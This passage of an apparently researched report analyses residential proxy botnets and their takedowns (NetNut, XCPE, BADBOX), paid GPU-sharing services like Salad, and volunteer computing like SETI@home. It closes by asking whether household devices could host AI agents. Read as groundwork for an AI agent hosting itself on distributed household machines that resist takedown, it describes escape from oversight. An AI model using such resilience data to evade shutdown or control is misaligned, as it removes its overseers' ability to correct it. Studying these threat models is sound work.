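His explanation could account for the old code and perhaps the domain, but Synthient had analysed the Popa SDK and found more direct evidence: traffic from NetNut's customers was leaving through it. This is strong evidence that NetNut was selling access to Popa devices, but it doesn't on its own show that NetNut ran the botnet, because proxy companies often buy capacity from one another. Google went further in July, saying that NetNut filled its botnet by distributing SDKs for home devices and had used Google accounts to control them.

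Alarum called the reports by Synthient and Qurium "demonstrably inaccurate" and rejected the word "botnet". It said its SDKs shared bandwidth without compromising the device, and that NetNut emphasised notice and consent and also checked its customers. Synthient had examined more than 20 publishers that distributed Popa and saw none of them ask for consent, although recent versions of the software could ask for it. Spur reported that an individual could sign up with NetNut, pay and start routing traffic without any meaningful check.

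On 2 July the FBI seized hundreds of domains linked to NetNut. Alarum's lawyer, Omer Weiss, then told Krebs on Security (2026) that the company would cooperate fully so that "any misuse of its infrastructure is thoroughly investigated". In that statement, Weiss didn't say who had misused it or concede that NetNut had enrolled anyone improperly. By 8 July, Alarum's website also displayed an FBI seizure notice, and the company's shares had lost about 67% of their value in a week.

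The FBI seized netnut.com, but NetNut's main sales site, netnut.io, stayed up at first. Some observers thought the FBI had taken the wrong domain. Other experts said that seizing the main domain could take longer for legal reasons, and that the operation had already disabled the control servers (Poireault, 2026, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*). A proxy company's website is therefore a poor guide to whether its network still works, and this also applies to ASOCKS.

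Estimates of how many devices NetNut lost differ. Google estimated that it had at least 2 million. Lumen saw 1.5 million to 2.5 million Popa addresses a day. Red Sky Alliance's *Popa Botnet Linked to Publicly Traded Israeli Firm* reports that Nokia saw 750,000 addresses in 24 hours while monitoring 26 of at least 359 relay servers. If those 26 servers were typical and no address appeared at more than one server, the whole network would have had about 10.4 million addresses a day. The total would be lower if devices switched between servers.

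### XCPE and code from the factory

Videostrong, the manufacturer that Google blames for the XCPE backdoor, also ran the botnet. Cybernews' *Certified Android TV maker Videostrong backdoored its own devices* reports that Videostrong's television boxes had Google's certification, which requires passing security tests. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the company got around the tests by loading the malicious code only after the box first started. Buyers who avoided uncertified boxes could still get an infected one.

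The backdoor's main component, x.cpe, reinstalls itself as follows:

1. When the box starts, a small program in its built-in system software runs with high privileges.
2. The program looks in a separate part of the box's storage, named /oem/, for a copy of x.cpe.
3. It installs that copy, even if the owner has deleted the app.
4. The backdoor contacts a control server for its settings, then keeps a connection open for commands.
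5. The operator can use this connection to install other programs, including proxyware.

Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* reports that the backdoor turns off Play Protect. Since August 2026, operators have also installed programs that exploit a security flaw to write to the system software, which makes them harder to remove. Synthient advises owners to throw the boxes away.

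The code was hard to remove from a box, but every sample that Google analysed received its commands through the same domain name. Taking down that domain could stop Videostrong from sending new commands. It wouldn't necessarily stop a proxy program already on the box, because such programs have their own control servers, so Google also acted against domains that controlled more than a dozen other malware families.

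The 1.3 million devices in the announcement are set-top boxes that XCPE enrolled. Videostrong's partners also spread their malware by other routes, so Google separately estimates that at least 10 million other devices, which didn't necessarily contain XCPE, will lose contact with their controllers. That estimate is a forecast made on the day of the announcement. Synthient's founder, Ben Brundage, called the 1.3 million figure "highly conservative".

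One of the proxy programs on the Android TV boxes came from AppSalt, which Krebs identifies with Honeygain. Oxylabs, part of the same group, Source, said it had no record of Videostrong, had suspended a supplier linked to a malware loader, and had sent a formal legal inquiry, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Google and Partners Dismantle XCPE Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes*.

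The code could have reached the boxes through that supplier without Oxylabs dealing with Videostrong. If so, Oxylabs' reply is accurate but suggests that its supplier checks failed.

Google also banned Videostrong and any future subsidiaries from making certified Android devices, and tightened its checks on manufacturers' system software. These measures target the recruitment of devices into proxy networks, which domain seizures don't affect. However, the ban doesn't cover boxes that use the free version of Android without Google's certification.

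### Losing control or losing recruitment

In a simple model, recruitment helps determine a pool's long-run size. Suppose *r* devices join each day and a share *d* of the pool leaves. A pool of *N* devices will have *N* + *r* − *dN* the next day. It stops changing when the number leaving, *dN*, equals the number joining, *r*, so over time its size tends to *r*/*d*.

The numbers in this example are invented. With *r* = 50,000 and *d* = 0.01, the pool approaches 50,000/0.01, or 5 million devices. The table starts from a pool of that size and compares two kinds of takedown. In one, the operator loses control of every device once but keeps recruiting at the same rate. In the other, it keeps control of existing devices but can't recruit new ones.

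| Days after the takedown | Operator loses control once | Operator loses recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.00 million |
| 30 | 1.30 million | 3.70 million |
| 90 | 2.98 million | 2.02 million |
| 180 | 4.18 million | 0.82 million |
| 365 | 4.87 million | 0.13 million |

Losing control of its existing devices looks far worse for an operator on the day of the takedown than losing the ability to recruit new ones, and it protects websites and households more in the first two months. From about day 69, the operator that can't recruit has the smaller pool. A takedown that removed both control and recruitment would leave the operator with no devices and no way to add more.

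Code left on the devices can make recovery much faster. If the operator found a way to contact its old devices after 30 days, it would regain 3.70 million of them. With the 1.30 million recruited in the meantime, it would be back at 5 million.

Owners rarely remove preinstalled code, so a network that relies on it needs fewer new devices to maintain its size but takes longer to rebuild. If only 0.2% of devices left each day, an operator could maintain the same 5 million by recruiting 10,000 a day instead of 50,000. But if it permanently lost control of those devices and kept recruiting at that rate, it would have only about 0.8 million after 90 days and 2.6 million after a year.

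Real networks are less regular than the model, because a takedown can frighten away suppliers and a large shipment of infected boxes can add thousands of devices at once. The model also excludes renting devices from a competitor, which is an operator's quickest way to recover.

### How networks came back

Popa had already survived the loss of most of its control domains. In July 2025, Google, HUMAN Security and Trend Micro acted against BADBOX 2.0, a botnet closely connected to the one that spread Popa. Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) reports that BADBOX 2.0 infected more than 10 million devices running Android without Google's security protections. Claremont Graduate University (2025) lists three ways the backdoor reached devices: the factory installed it, the device downloaded it when first switched on, or the owner installed an infected app from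 an unofficial store.

Qurium found that the operation took down most of Popa's long-used control domains and that somebody registered several dozen new ones immediately afterwards. Within a year, Popa had between 1.5 million and 2.5 million addresses a day. Losing the domains therefore didn't end the botnet, but without a count from just before the operation, we can't tell how much of the old pool returned. The devices could have been old ones that received new instructions, newly infected ones, or both.

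The people behind BADBOX also seem to have kept a supply of devices. On 18 November 2026, HUMAN Security's *HUMAN Disrupts BADBOX 3.0* (2026) announced action against another operation on cheap television boxes. The boxes carried new backdoors and some code seen in earlier versions. HUMAN believes that PXYEDGE, a proxy network that uses these boxes, is the successor to BADBOX 2.0's proxy network and runs on some of the same servers.

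Operators had enrolled the same boxes in 11 proxy networks. Shutting down one network would leave each box relaying traffic for the other ten, and its owner would see no sign of the change.

Customers who lose access to one network can also switch to a similar one. Brundage said that NetNut became much more popular after the IPIDEA takedown, and the two networks had been similar in size, quality and price.

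Google observed that operators who lost their own devices started buying capacity from competitors and reselling it. IPIDEA had done this by July, according to Krebs on Security. A brand can therefore return to the market without regaining any devices. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Google's warning that operators also switch quickly to new malware loaders or rival SDKs.

Many networks already shared addresses. IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* reports that about nine in ten IPIDEA addresses also appeared in the pools of supposed competitors. Proxyway sent nearly seven million requests through a seller named Smartproxy.org and collected about 2.02 million addresses. *Smartproxy.org Impersonates Our Brand And Routes Users Into IPs Tied To IPIDEA* (Kazlauskas, 2026) reports that 38% of those addresses were also on a list of IPIDEA exit nodes.

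Kazlauskas has a reason to want Smartproxy.org to look bad, because he works for Decodo, which used to be called Smartproxy. But Proxyway did the test, and a 38% overlap is too high to be a coincidence. He cites an IPinfo estimate that only about 40% of the addresses in a residential pool are still there a month later, so two lists made a month apart could overlap by only about 40% even if they came from the same devices. The result is consistent with Smartproxy.org getting most of its supply from IPIDEA, though some households may have had two kinds of proxy code.

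Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown* gives the most detailed figures on what happened after July. The company found that 78.8% of NetNut's newest addresses reappeared in other proxy networks within 14 days, and that 27.85% of all NetNut addresses remained reachable through Bright Data. It attributes 33 million exit nodes to NetNut in a month, and estimates that the takedown removed about 1.06 million addresses from the whole market beyond normal churn.

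This is consistent with Google's statement that NetNut lost millions of devices, because NetNut can lose a device that another operator still uses. Layer3 Intel's figures don't establish that Bright Data bought access from NetNut, since a household might have both a Popa television box and a separate television running a Bright Data game. Internet providers also reassign addresses, so some of the addresses that reappeared may have belonged to different homes.

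An older case suggests that a takedown can have a lasting effect. Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* reports 78% fewer infected machines a year after the company acted against the botnet. In the model, a pool that shrank by about 0.4% a day would lose the same share in a year. But Glupteba's operators had resumed some activity, on smart devices and on platforms that Google didn't control.

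## Apps that pay gamers to run AI work for unknown customers

Proxy networks sell the use of a household's internet connection, while other companies sell the use of its graphics card, or GPU. This chip does many calculations at once. It draws the scenes in games and can also run AI models that generate text and images. Salad, one of these companies, pays people to run its customers' jobs on their gaming PCs. According to Salad's *SCE Architectural Overview*, owners leave these PCs unused for an average of 22 hours a day.

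Salad has several competitors. On Vast.ai, owners set their own prices. Akash runs Homenode for people with an RTX 4090 or 5090, two of NVIDIA's most powerful consumer graphics cards. Dispersed (2026), part of the Render Network, also rewards people for contributing their machines.

### From installation to payment

A PC becomes a compute worker for Salad in these steps:

1. The owner installs Salad's Windows app and chooses what to share and which types of job to accept.
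2. The app sets up a separate Linux system on the PC. Salad tests the GPU's speed before admitting it, and keeps scoring the machine's performance and availability afterwards.
3. When the owner is away and the PC is idle, the app requests work.
4. Salad sends the PC an encrypted container, a package that holds the customer's program and everything it needs to run, often including an AI model.
5. The PC decrypts the container and runs it. The customer might send it descriptions of pictures, for example, and receive the finished pictures over the internet.
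6. When the job ends, Salad deletes the container and its data from the PC. The owner can spend the earnings on gift cards, games, PayPal credit or cryptocurrency.

Vast.ai requires more setup from GPU owners, who have to install Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and configure their network. This can take as little as an hour. An undated estimate from the research firm Sacra puts Vast.ai at more than 17,000 GPUs from 350 owners, or about 49 each. Most of its capacity therefore probably comes from businesses, so Salad is the better example of what ordinary households can supply.

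### What the owner and the customer can see

Salad runs each container inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Software called a hypervisor separates the virtual machine from Windows, so a job shouldn't be able to read the owner's files. Salad also blocks incoming connections to the container by default. It doesn't say in its overview whether a job can contact other devices in the home, such as a camera or printer. If it can, the job poses the same danger as an exit node whose operator doesn't restrict destinations.

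Protecting the job from the owner is harder, because the owner controls the machine. The PC has to decrypt the container to run it, and a skilled owner might then be able to read the customer's data from memory. Salad monitors for intrusion, and if it detects an attempt, it destroys the job's environment and bans the machine, according to Salad's *The orchestration cloud*.

Salad reports no known leaks, but some could have gone unnoticed. Its security audit, a SOC 2 Type I, covers the design of its safeguards at one point in time, not how well they work over several months. Salad lists medical data covered by the US privacy law HIPAA as unsuitable for its network.

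In normal use, owners can see that a job is running and how much electricity and data it uses, but not who the customer is or what the job produces. Customers can choose the country and type of GPU but don't learn the owner's name. As with a relay, any outside server that a job contacts sees the household's IP address.

### When the owner wants the PC back

Salad watches for demanding programs, such as games, and stops running customers' containers on the PC if it finds one. The owner can also pause the app or shut down the PC at any time, and the PC can lose power. In each case the job stops without warning, and the customer loses everything it had stored on that PC.

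Salad then starts the job on another PC with the same type of GPU. The new PC has to download the container, which can be up to 35 gigabytes. At 100 megabits a second, that would take about 47 minutes. Customers who can't wait can keep several copies of a job running at once.

How much work the customer loses in an interruption depends on the task. Salad says that Civitai, a website for sharing image-generation models and making pictures with them, produces 10 million images a day on more than 600 of Salad's GPUs. That averages about one image every five seconds per GPU, so an interruption would lose a few seconds of work, and Civitai could send the request to another machine. Salad also says that more than 99% of requests succeed on the first attempt.

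An interrupted ten-hour training run would have to start again unless it had regularly saved its progress somewhere else. If it saved every 30 minutes, an interruption at a random moment would lose 15 minutes of work on average, plus the time needed to restart. Salad advises against using its network for databases that need permanent storage, or for programs that depend on one machine staying available. An AI agent would also need to store its state elsewhere.

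Vast.ai's main type of rental, "on demand", gives owners less flexibility. They must keep the machine available until the rental's agreed end date, according to *How Much Money Can You Earn Renting Out Your GPU on Vast.ai?* (2026), so an owner who took the GPU back early to play a game would break the contract. Owners can also offer cheaper, interruptible rentals, in which customers bid for the machine and a higher bid pauses the current job.

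### Machines, prices and pay

Salad claims more than 16,000 GPUs in daily use, mostly NVIDIA cards from the RTX 3060 to the RTX 5090. It also says more than 450,000 GPUs have contributed since 2018, so most of them are not active on a given day.

Vast.ai says that an RTX 5090 typically earns its owner $0.30 to $0.60 an hour, and that customers pay about 25% more than the owner receives. Salad's hourly rates depend on the card and the priority the customer pays for, according to its *Network Monitor*. Owners of cards in high demand get jobs more consistently, but the jobs don't necessarily pay more.

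If a PC draws 300 watts while working and electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, each hour of work uses 0.3 kilowatt-hours, which costs $0.06. The next table subtracts this cost from the most an owner could earn at several advertised prices. The RTX 5090 prices come from TechRadar's *You can now rent a $3000 Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU*, and the others come from Salad.

| GPU and service | Customer pays per hour | Owner earns at most | Left after electricity |
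|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, Vast.ai | $0.32 | $0.26 | $0.20 |
| RTX 5090, Salad | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.19 |
| RTX 4090, Salad | $0.18 | $0.18 | $0.12 |
| RTX 3090, Salad | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.04 |
| Cheapest GPU, Salad | $0.015 | $0.015 | –$0.045 |

The Salad rows don't subtract the company's share, so owners would earn less than shown at these prices. But these are starting prices, some of them undated, and customers pay more for higher priority. A PC with an RTX 5090 could draw 600 watts, which would double the electricity cost to $0.12 an hour. One with a very weak card might draw only 75 watts, which would cost $0.015 an hour, so its owner would break even at Salad's lowest price.

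Owners also pay for electricity while they wait for work. Salad advises them to turn off sleep mode and leave the app running overnight, but it doesn't always have a job for them. When it doesn't, the PC can mine cryptocurrency.

In 2024, Salad claimed that many owners earned $100 to $200 a month. That requires 15 to 30 cents an hour from a PC working 22 hours a day, which is plausible for a powerful card with almost constant work. Most people who tried Salad must have earned far less. Salad says it has paid out more than $7 million, or about $16 for each of the 450,000 GPUs. Even if the rest had earned nothing, only about 16% of the GPUs could have earned $100 over their whole time on the network. Many owners probably left quickly, so the average is a poor guide to what someone who runs the app every day earns.

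### Selling the connection as well

Owners can let Salad use their internet connection as well as their GPU. Salad's *What is bandwidth sharing?* describes this as relaying video "for premium streaming platforms" and presents the pay as a bonus on top of GPU earnings.

In an undated sales sheet, Salad offers VPN providers the home internet connections of people who run its app, so that the VPNs' users can reach streaming services through them. If a service blocked one home, Salad would quickly switch to another. The streaming service is the site being visited and may not be a willing customer. Salad warns the people who run its app that a service may restrict their IP address for a day or two.

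According to the sheet, 53,052 machines were online in 24 hours, over three times Salad's current figure for GPUs. The comparison is rough, because the figures may be years apart and a PC doesn't need a good graphics card to relay video.

### AI pornography on gamers' PCs

In April 2024, 404 Media's *Idle GPUs Are the Devil's Workshop* reported that Salad was using gamers' PCs to generate pornography. Salad had acknowledged this type of work on its help site, where *Workload Preferences* tells owners that some customers "run jobs that produce images and data of an adult nature".

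404 Media identified Civitai as one of Salad's customers. Civitai confirmed that Salad handled some of its image generation, but neither company would say how much. 404 Media had previously found that Civitai made it easy to create sexual images of real people without their consent. 404 Media had no evidence that Salad's PCs had produced such images, but considered it possible because Civitai had few protections against them at the time.

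Owners could refuse adult content, but the reporter's app had it switched on by default. The option to turn it off appeared only after he chose to configure job types manually. Moderators on Salad's Discord server claimed that adult content was off by default. PC Gamer's *An AI company has been generating porn with gamers' idle GPU time* describes a separate test in which it was also on and the opt-out was easy to miss. Two independent tests are better evidence than the moderators' claim, although the default may have differed between versions or countries.

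Even owners who saw the setting couldn't tell from it whether their PCs were generating pornography. The moderators said that Salad classified every job using Stable Diffusion, an image-generation model, as adult content, so a PC with the option on might have been generating only landscapes. 404 Media suggested that Salad might not be able to see the images either and had labelled them all as a precaution.

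Salad acknowledged 404 Media's request for comment but didn't answer its specific questions, including why it treated all image generation as adult content. Salad says on its help site that it deletes all generated material as soon as a job ends, and blocks adult jobs in countries where possessing adult material is illegal. Deletion keeps the images away from the owner and other people who use the PC, but it also leaves the owner no way to find out what the PC made.

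Salad told owners that refusing adult jobs might sometimes reduce their earnings. It also said it didn't plan to make customers with such jobs "the core of our business model". PC Gamer was particularly uncomfortable with the rewards, which included vouchers for games popular with children.

Salad's help site still listed a guide to adult-content preferences in July 2026. Salad's *Enable All Hardware* advised owners who wanted to earn as much as possible to turn on every available option under "Workload Preferences", the menu that contained the adult-content setting. An owner who followed that advice could accept adult jobs while meaning only to enable hardware.

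### Who can stop a job

An owner can stop a running job by pausing the app, and can refuse broad categories of work. This has little effect on the customer, because Salad moves the job to another PC. Owners can't refuse a particular customer, because they don't know who the customers are.

The platform can stop a customer's jobs on every PC at once, if it knows enough about the jobs to decide that it should. OctoML, another company that supplied Civitai with computing power, stopped working with Civitai after 404 Media reported that OctoML had found material that "could be categorized as child pornography". According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, Civitai then looked for a new provider and told its users to complain to OctoML. Civitai temporarily had trouble generating images but continued with other suppliers. In November 2026, Salad was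 still advertising Civitai as a customer.

Payment companies can put pressure on a customer without knowing where its jobs run. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai later banned models designed to depict real people, citing payment processors and new legislation. The ban applied no matter whose GPUs generated the images, so it reached further than OctoML's decision.

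Salad said in a press release distributed by Chainwire (2026) that it also relied on traditional payment processors and was exploring cryptocurrency payments with Golem, a decentralised computing network. It said its aim was efficiency, but cryptocurrency payments could also make it harder for a payment company to cut off a customer.

### ESEA's hidden bitcoin miner

A company can also use gamers' GPUs without asking. In 2013, E-Sports Entertainment (ESEA) charged players of Counter-Strike and other shooting games $6.95 a month to compete on servers protected against cheating. They had to install an anti-cheat program that gave ESEA full administrative access to their PCs.

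The New Jersey Attorney General's *Complaint* (2013) alleges that ESEA's software developer used the program to install a bitcoin miner, with help and approval from co-founder Eric Thunberg. From 12 to 30 April, the miner ran on players' GPUs while they were away, which it detected partly by checking whether the mouse was moving. The developer allegedly sold the bitcoins and put the money in his own bank account.

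The state alleged that the miner had used more than 14,000 computers. Thunberg first reported earnings of $280 and then raised the figure to $3,602.21, according to GameSpot's *E-Sports Entertainment agrees on settlement with the state of New Jersey*. The higher figure is about 26 cents per computer, which would pay for just over four hours of electricity at the $0.06 an hour used above. Any player whose PC mined for longer probably paid more for the electricity than the miner earned per computer.

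ESEA agreed to a $1 million settlement but had to pay only $325,000 right away. KitGuru reports that the state would waive the rest if the company followed the terms for ten years. ESEA and Thunberg denied the state's allegations, and Thunberg told PCGamesN that the Attorney General's announcement showed "a deep misunderstanding of the facts".

Salad's app also waits until the owner is away before using the GPU, but the owner installed it for that purpose and can pause it. ESEA's players had agreed only to an anti-cheat program. The miner's developer didn't have to recruit or pay them, because that program was already on their PCs and had the access he needed.

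## Volunteer computing: what people have donated and for how long

People have also run strangers' programs on their home computers for free, to help with research. The earliest of these volunteer computing projects, in 1996 and 1997, searched for prime numbers and tried to break codes (Anderson, 2019, *BOINC*). David Anderson directed SETI@home, one of the best-known projects, and led the development of BOINC, the free software that most projects use. Researchers have used these projects to measure how long home computers stay in a network and how often they are available. Proxy operators rarely disclose these figures for their own networks.

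### How a home computer does its share

SETI@home searched for signs of extraterrestrial life in recordings from radio telescopes, mainly the one at Arecibo in Puerto Rico. *SETI@home* (2025), the team's own account, explains that the project cut the recordings into "workunits", each covering 107 seconds of a narrow band of frequencies. A computer could search one workunit without data from the others.

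BOINC handles such a job in these steps:

1. The volunteer installs BOINC, chooses one or more projects and creates an account with each.
2. BOINC contacts the project's server, describes the computer's hardware and asks for work. The connection starts inside the home, as it does with an exit node.
3. BOINC downloads the project's program and the job's data. It also checks a digital signature on the program, which should stop someone who breaks into the server from sending malware to volunteers.
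4. The job runs in the background, by default only when nobody is using the computer. Most programs save their progress every few minutes.
5. BOINC uploads the answer, and the server usually compares it with another computer's answer to the same job.
6. If no answer arrives by the deadline, the server sends the job to another computer.

Folding@home simulates how proteins fold and uses its own software. *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009) describes the project's launch in October 2000 as a screen saver that ran the simulations.

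Volunteer computing saves research projects a lot of money because volunteers pay for the computers, electricity and internet connection. Anderson estimates that a large BOINC project costs about $100,000 a year to run, and that the same computing power would cost $42 million a year from Amazon.

### Checking the answers

Home computers sometimes return wrong answers because they overheat or the software has a bug. Some volunteers also fake results to get credit for work they haven't done.

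*Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids* (Kondo, Araujo and colleagues, 2006) measured how often volunteers' computers return wrong results. The researchers ran a test program through BOINC on about 4,400 computers for three months, then analysed the roughly 600 that had contributed more than a week of processor time. On average, 0.22% of a computer's results were wrong. About 35% of the computers returned at least one wrong result, but a tenth of those computers produced 70% of the errors.

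The true error rate may be higher, because the researchers looked only for badly formatted files and impossible values, and would have missed wrong answers that were plausible.

SETI@home sent each workunit to two computers. If their answers disagreed, it sent the workunit to a third, and so on until two agreed. It allowed small differences, such as 0.1 hertz in a signal's frequency, because processors round numbers differently.

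Suppose each computer is wrong with probability *p*, errors are independent, and the server accepts an answer once two out of three computers give it. The chance of accepting a wrong answer is then at most 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. With *p* = 0.0022, that is about 1 in 69,000, compared with 1 in 455 for a single computer. This is an upper limit because it assumes that any two wrong answers match. It doesn't cover volunteers who agree to submit the same false answer.

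Doing every job twice halves a project's capacity. SETI@home later checked computers with a good record only occasionally, which reduced the extra work to a few percent. Comparing results works only if two honest computers get the same answer, or nearly the same.

### How many people took part

The available counts measure different things, and some include people who left long ago.

| Project | Date | Size |
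|---|---|---|
| SETI@home | Peak, after the 1999 launch | About 1 million active participants |
| SETI@home | 2006 | 350,000 active computers |
| SETI@home | 2020 | 140,000 active computers |
| All BOINC projects | March 2020 | Over 790,000 active computers |
| Folding@home | April 2020 | Over 700,000 volunteers |

Nearly six million people had taken part in SETI@home by July 2006, according to Charlene Anderson's *Searching for E.T. and the Cure for Cancer* (2006). Only about 188,000 of them, or 3%, were active in February 2006, based on the computers that Anderson and Fedak counted in *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*.

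SETI@home's computing power still grew sixfold between 2006 and 2020, because newer computers were much faster and many had graphics processors. The type of device can matter more than the number of devices. Anderson's *Exa-Scale Volunteer Computing* notes that Folding@home reached a petaFLOPS (a thousand trillion calculations per second) with 40,000 PlayStation 3 consoles. BOINC later reached it with 600,000 ordinary computers.

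SETI@home's organisers stopped sending out work on 31 March 2020, although about 140,000 computers were still taking part. The SETI Institute (2020) reported that the team had analysed all the data it needed for the time being, and that managing the volunteers' computers took too much effort. The volunteers could switch to other BOINC projects, but in 2006 only 16.8% of SETI@home users were taking part in one.

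BOINC's current number of computers is harder to determine. The March 2020 figure comes from *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (2021). A November 2021 count gives only about 136,000 active computers and 34,000 participants. The end of SETI@home could account for only about 140,000 of the difference, so the two counts probably define "active" differently. Anderson's 2019 paper describes a slower decline, from about a million volunteers in the early years to around 200,000.

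Folding@home's volunteers contributed 2.43 exaFLOPS to COVID-19 research in April 2020, nearly 60 times BOINC's reported computing power a month earlier. This is good evidence that an urgent cause can attract a lot of computing power. But the figure covers only one month early in the pandemic, and later counts would be needed to tell how many volunteers stayed.

### How long computers stay

Anderson and Fedak studied SETI@home's records in February 2006, when 331,785 computers had completed work within the previous two weeks. Computers that hadn't contacted the server for at least a month had stayed for an average of 91 days, measured from their first contact to their last.

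This is an underestimate because it leaves out computers that were still taking part, including those that had stayed the longest. Resetting BOINC also made one computer look like two, each with a shorter stay.

If computers stayed for 91 days on average, SETI@home would have needed about 3,600 new ones a day (331,785 divided by 91) to stay the same size.

Heien, Kondo and Anderson (2010), in *Correlated Resource Models of Internet End Hosts*, used records of 2.7 million SETI@home computers from January 2006 to September 2010. They found that the lengths of stay fit a Weibull distribution, a curve often used for lifetimes. If its time unit is days, which the paper doesn't state, the share of computers still taking part after *t* days is:

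*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/135)^0.58)

The table applies this formula.

| Days since joining | Share still taking part |
|---|---|
| 30 | 66% |
| 90 | 45% |
| 180 | 31% |
| 365 | 17% |
| 730 | 7% |

Half the computers would be gone after about 72 days, but the average stay would be about 213 days because a minority stayed for years. Because the exponent of 0.58 is below 1, a computer becomes less likely to leave the longer it has stayed. A new computer had a 17% chance of lasting a year, while one that had already lasted a year had a 41% chance of lasting another. This difference would not appear in the takedown model above, in which the same share of devices leaves every day.

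Newer and more powerful computers tended to leave sooner, and Heien and colleagues couldn't explain why. The timing of the study may partly explain this, since a computer that joined in 2009 couldn't have stayed for three years by September 2010.

### How often they are available

A computer can belong to a project for years and still be switched off half the time. For *On Correlated Availability in Internet-Distributed Systems* (2008), Kondo, Andrzejak and Anderson modified BOINC to record when 112,268 computers had a processor free for volunteer work between April 2007 and February 2008. About 81% of the computers were in homes.

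On average, the processor was available 62% of the time. The average uninterrupted stretch was 20 hours, but the median was eight hours, so a job that needed a full day would often have to stop and resume. In western Europe, availability fell by about 20% at night, possibly because more people there switched their computers off.

Anderson and Fedak's earlier figures are similar. BOINC was running 81% of the time, and owners' settings allowed it to compute for 84% of that time, or 68% overall.

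Other households might allow less. In 2006, 71.9% of SETI@home users had chosen to let BOINC run while they were using the computer, even though the default was to wait until the computer was idle.

### Why people joined and what made them stop

The SETI@home team cites studies that found volunteers wanted to support the science, compete with others and belong to a community. BOINC encourages competition by awarding credit for completed jobs. One unit of credit represents a day's work by a processor that does a billion calculations per second.

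Volunteers cared about credit, even though it has no cash value in most projects. SETI@home published rankings of its top contributors, and some volunteers bought computers with several graphics processors just to run SETI@home. Others formed teams and recruited friends and family to improve their team's ranking. Anderson found that volunteers were reluctant to join new projects where they would start with zero credit, so BOINC began adding up each person's credit across all projects.

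In 2006, the 27% of SETI@home users who had more than one computer in the project supplied 59% of its computers. One user had 2,987. Surveys that Anderson cites found that most volunteers were middle-aged men who worked in IT, so other households may behave differently.

Falling publicity contributed a lot to the decline. Anderson told Inverse that early media coverage brought in about two million people, but journalists then lost interest and the projects had no money for advertising. He cites an estimate that 5% to 10% of people who learn about volunteer computing take part. However, more publicity might not have been enough, since Intel, HTC and Samsung all promoted their own versions of BOINC without significantly increasing participation in the long term.

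The reasons individual volunteers left are less clear. Anderson mentions that BOINC can make cooling fans noisy, interrupt films and slow the computer down when it starts. Electricity bills may have put others off. The server's records look the same whether a volunteer lost interest or bought a new computer and never reinstalled BOINC.

### David McOwen and the college's computers

Some volunteers donated computers that belonged to someone else. In 2006, SETI@home users said about 64,500 of their computers, or 19% of the total, were at work or school. Many employers and schools may have agreed to this, but the records don't show how many.

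Distributed.net was a volunteer project that was trying to break a code as part of a public challenge. David McOwen, a systems administrator at the state-run DeKalb Technical College in Georgia, installed its software on a number of the college's computers. The state prosecuted him under its computer crime law.

According to a news report circulated by the mailing list Information Security News, a spokesman for the state's attorney general said the college's written rules banned unauthorised software and that McOwen had ignored them. McOwen said college officials had given him permission, and his lawyer said he had never seen such a policy.

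In January 2002, McOwen pleaded guilty to seven counts of computer trespass and one of computer theft, all felonies. The Georgia Attorney General's *Attorney General Announces Plea and Sentence in State Computer Crime Case* (2002) gives the sentence as one year's probation on each count, $2,100 in restitution to the college and 80 hours of community service that did not involve computers. Prosecutors had earlier backed away from a figure of $415,000.

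Bonisteel (2002) reports that McOwen's supporters, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considered this outcome far better than the years in prison he could have faced. Techdirt's *Distributed Computing Lawsuit Settled* (2002) argues that he had committed no crime and might have won at trial.

McOwen pleaded guilty, so no trial tested his claim that he had permission. The case still shows that a harmless purpose doesn't protect someone who installs such software on an employer's computers. Prosecutors treated the installation as trespass even though he was an administrator with legitimate access to the machines.

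### Where the precedent applies

Volunteers could find out whom they were helping. BOINC lets them choose a project by name or field of research, and most projects have come from universities and other research institutions. They could also see what their computers had helped to produce. *A brief history of BOINC* (Anderson, 2022) reports that BOINC contributed to more than 1,000 research papers. Salad's users, by contrast, get paid but don't know who its customers are. SETI@home's record is therefore weak evidence of how long people would donate their computers to an unknown customer.

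The work also suited unreliable computers. A project that doesn't need results quickly can set deadlines of several weeks, so it hardly matters if someone switches a computer off for the weekend. In 2019, BOINC had no way to rush a particular job or guarantee when it would be ready.

The jobs didn't depend on one another either. Kondo, Andrzejak and Anderson used their availability records to simulate a task in which all the computers had to wait for one another every ten minutes. Even when they chose the computers that had been available most often, one machine that was almost always off held up a group of 300. Grouping computers with similar speeds and hours of availability often made the task at least ten times faster, but they tested this only in simulation.

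A project could also lose any home computer without losing track of its work, because the project's server kept the list of jobs and the finished results. Data stored only on volunteers' computers would be less safe, since any of them could disappear for good. BOINC's developers have worked on a way to spread coded pieces of a file across many computers, so that the file can survive the loss of some of them. A server still has to collect the surviving pieces and rebuild the missing ones.

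## Whether household devices have the capacity to run AI agents

An AI agent is harder to host than a volunteer computing job because each action depends on the result of the previous one, so a machine that goes offline can delay all the later ones. The computing capacity a household device needs depends on which parts of the agent run on it.

### The parts of an agent

An agent consists of a model, a program that loops through actions, and a stored state.

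The model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to predict what text comes next. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The loop program sends the model a goal and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to use a tool, and the program carries out the request and sends back the result. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished.

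The tools an AI agent uses are mostly short functions that read or edit a file, query a database or run a test, according to Tom's Hardware's *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI*. They run on a computer's ordinary processor, while the model usually needs a GPU or similar chip.

The choice of loop program makes a big difference to how well a model performs. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* quotes results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, where the model scored 33.9% with one program and 49.6% with another.

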